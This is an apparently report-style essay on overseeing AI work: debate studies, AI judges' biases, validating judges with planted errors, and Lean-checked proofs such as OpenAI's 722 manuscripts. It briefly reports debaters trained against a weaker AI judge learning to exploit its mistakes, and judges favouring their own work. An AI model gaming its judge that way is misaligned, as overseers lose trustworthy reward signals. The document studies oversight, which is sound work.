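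The best-known result in favour of debate comes from Akbir Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a long story, and the judges, who had not, answered questions about it. After reading debates, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without help. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. There, judges agreed more often with stronger models and so became less accurate.

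Those judges lacked a text, and a debater could settle a question by quoting the right sentence from it. A judge who lacks expertise is harder to help, because there may be no single sentence that settles the question. Carro and colleagues note that in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which didn't hide a text from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

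Their own experiment tested judges who lacked expertise. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges chose the true claim.

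| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate about the claim | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser about the claim | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is unimpressive. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The two groups' accuracy also differed by ten points before either had read anything. The debate group may therefore have started unusually low by chance, which could explain some of its improvement.

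An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the result. People judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm opinions. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard from a single adviser. Both studies suggest that hearing the other side protects people from a persuasive but mistaken adviser. But the protection is modest, and a training signal that is right 58% of the time would still reward many wrong answers.

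Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler version and found no overall benefit. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could ask GPT-3.5 for help and knew that it was usually right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of the four correctly. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

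Participants improved from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. To score 71% overall, they must have been wrong on about 103 of the 576 it got right.

People who read arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. They followed the model less readily and were more accurate when it was wrong, which could be useful even if their average accuracy was no better. But if the model were right 95% of the time and people overruled it as often as they did here, their accuracy would be only about 80%, so a developer who wanted the most correct answers would use the model alone. A developer worried about a rare but very serious mistake might still have people review the answers,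 provided they could only flag doubtful ones for further checking and not replace them.

It is unclear how long debate will keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system became stronger. In a 2026 experiment described by Carro and colleagues, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved the judge's accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit its mistakes.

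### AI judges

An AI judge can read thousands of answers in the time a person needs for one, and apply the same instructions to all of them. It may also be more accurate. In the COVID-19 study, language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

AI judges make their own systematic mistakes. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether leading models could choose the sounder of two plans for a machine learning experiment when the plans differed by one planted flaw. The models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their choices depended on which plan came first. They also favoured plans that were specific, open about procedure and conventional, even when those features contained the flaw. For example, a plan might specify that it will use whichever version of a model does best on the final test. That detail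 makes the plan look careful, but choosing this way means the test result is no longer a fair measure of the model.

Running each comparison in both orders reduces the effect of position, but it does not correct for a preference for a particular style or for a model's own work. Such a preference may have affected OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval. In Wang and colleagues' small study, ChatGPT found fault with all four human reviews of the paper but not with its own critique, which it said deserved an 8. The four people who read that critique gave the paper a 5 or a 6.

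Using several AI judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues told some judges on AI panels to start from a false belief, and found that panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and models instructed to believe something false may not argue like people who do believe it.

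Developers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This works when people are reliable. If they often can't tell good work from bad, the comparison favours the wrong judge. Suppose that one of two answers is better, that people pick it with probability h and the AI judge with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent:

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

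With people right 60% of the time, three possible AI judges would compare like this:

| AI judge | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with its own mistakes | 60% | 52% |
| Excellent, with its own mistakes | 95% | 59% |
| Weak, with the same mistakes as people | 60% | 100% |

A developer who picks the judge that agrees most often with people will pick the one that copies their mistakes. The excellent judge scores only slightly higher on agreement than the weak judge that makes its own mistakes. To find the best of the three, the developer needs some answers it can check without asking these people.

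### Planted errors and later results

One way to test judges is to plant errors in some pieces of good work, without telling the judges which pieces, and see whether they find the errors. OpenAI used planted bugs to compare code reviewers, and the AAAI conference used planted faults to test its AI reviewer.

Planted errors can also improve an estimate of how much real work is faulty:

share that is faulty = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

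Suppose judges catch 70% of planted errors, wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and flag 12% of a model's real output. The estimated share of that output with errors is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 11%. If the judges catch errors only slightly more often than they flag sound work, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless. In that case the judges' approval means very little, which is useful for the developer to know before training on it.

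The estimate is accurate only if judges catch the model's real mistakes as often as they catch the planted errors. If the real mistakes are subtler and judges catch only 35% of them, the true share is about 23%, twice the first estimate. *Tampered ML* acknowledges a similar problem. Its models compared two nearly identical plans, one of which had a single flaw. A real proposal may have several connected weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with, so the models would probably do worse on real proposals.

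A developer can also compare a judge's verdict with the eventual result, as the Stanford researchers did when they had people carry out the research ideas. The result can show that judges were wrong in a way that nobody thought to test with planted flaws. But carrying out those ideas took up to three months, and many results take far longer. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

Results are also missing for the work that judges reject. If a hospital follows only the advice its doctors approve, it will never learn how often they reject good advice. In research, where a failed project does less harm, a funder could pay for a few rejected proposals, chosen at random, and see how they turn out.

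### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument line by line. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Neither the author's reputation nor the style of the proof affects the result.

Checking of this kind has become more valuable as models produce mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

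About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use Lean. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code anyway. A better reason to trust a Lean proof is that a wrong sign in an essential step would normally stop the program from accepting it.

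A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy x^k + y^k = z^k when k is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so someone who writes "natural numbers" and forgets to exclude zero has made a different claim. The table includes a mistake in the opposite direction.

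| Numbers that the statement covers | What it means | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers, including zero | False, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | Lean accepts the statement, but nobody can prove it |
| Natural numbers above zero | Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean can check a genuine proof |
| Natural numbers below zero | Nothing, because there are none | Lean accepts a trivial proof |

The first mistake becomes apparent when the proof fails. The mistake in the last row is more dangerous for oversight because the proof is valid, but the theorem never applies because its condition is impossible. A real case would be harder to spot, since that condition could be in a definition hundreds of lines away.

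Lean code may also prove less than its paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena describes as an impressive result in itself. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think the whole conjecture had been checked.

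A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the paper easily, but not always. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main library, whose contents human experts check carefully. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what it proves. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out a false statement, but not one that is weaker than the intended theorem.

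Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines were too much for the author's computer, and Anthropic had to provide access to a much larger one. The checking program can also have faults, and in 2026 Lean's developers had to fix one that affected its soundness. Xena predicts that OpenAI's code will pass all these tests, but points out that in November nobody had yet done them systematically.

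Mathematicians disagree about how fast to formalise mathematics with AI. Some enthusiasts want all of it formalised as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, like the aim but warn that a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage. A slightly wrong definition could cause such damage. If thousands of later theorems use it, their proofs may all be valid even though none of the theorems means what people think.

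A computer can check a formal proof, so the referee no longer has to follow a 60-page argument and can concentrate on what the theorem states, which is usually much shorter. Few other fields can check work this way. For example, a court can't run a program to confirm that a contract is fair, and nobody has a formal statement of what makes a short story good.

### Tasks without a check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. They are therefore also testing models on long, messy projects. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

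Part of the gap probably comes from training. A developer can reward a model millions of times for a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. It can give fewer rewards for open-ended projects, and those rewards depend on opinions with all the faults described above. If this explains part of the gap, better ways of judging open-ended work would help developers improve models as well as oversee them.

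The evidence for the gap also depends on human judgment. One reviewer's rejection would mean little, since conference committees often disagree about the same paper, but a clear rejection by several experts suggests that experts can still see what is wrong with such papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers start to accept the papers, someone will have to repeat the experiments to find out whether the research has improved or has only become more convincing.
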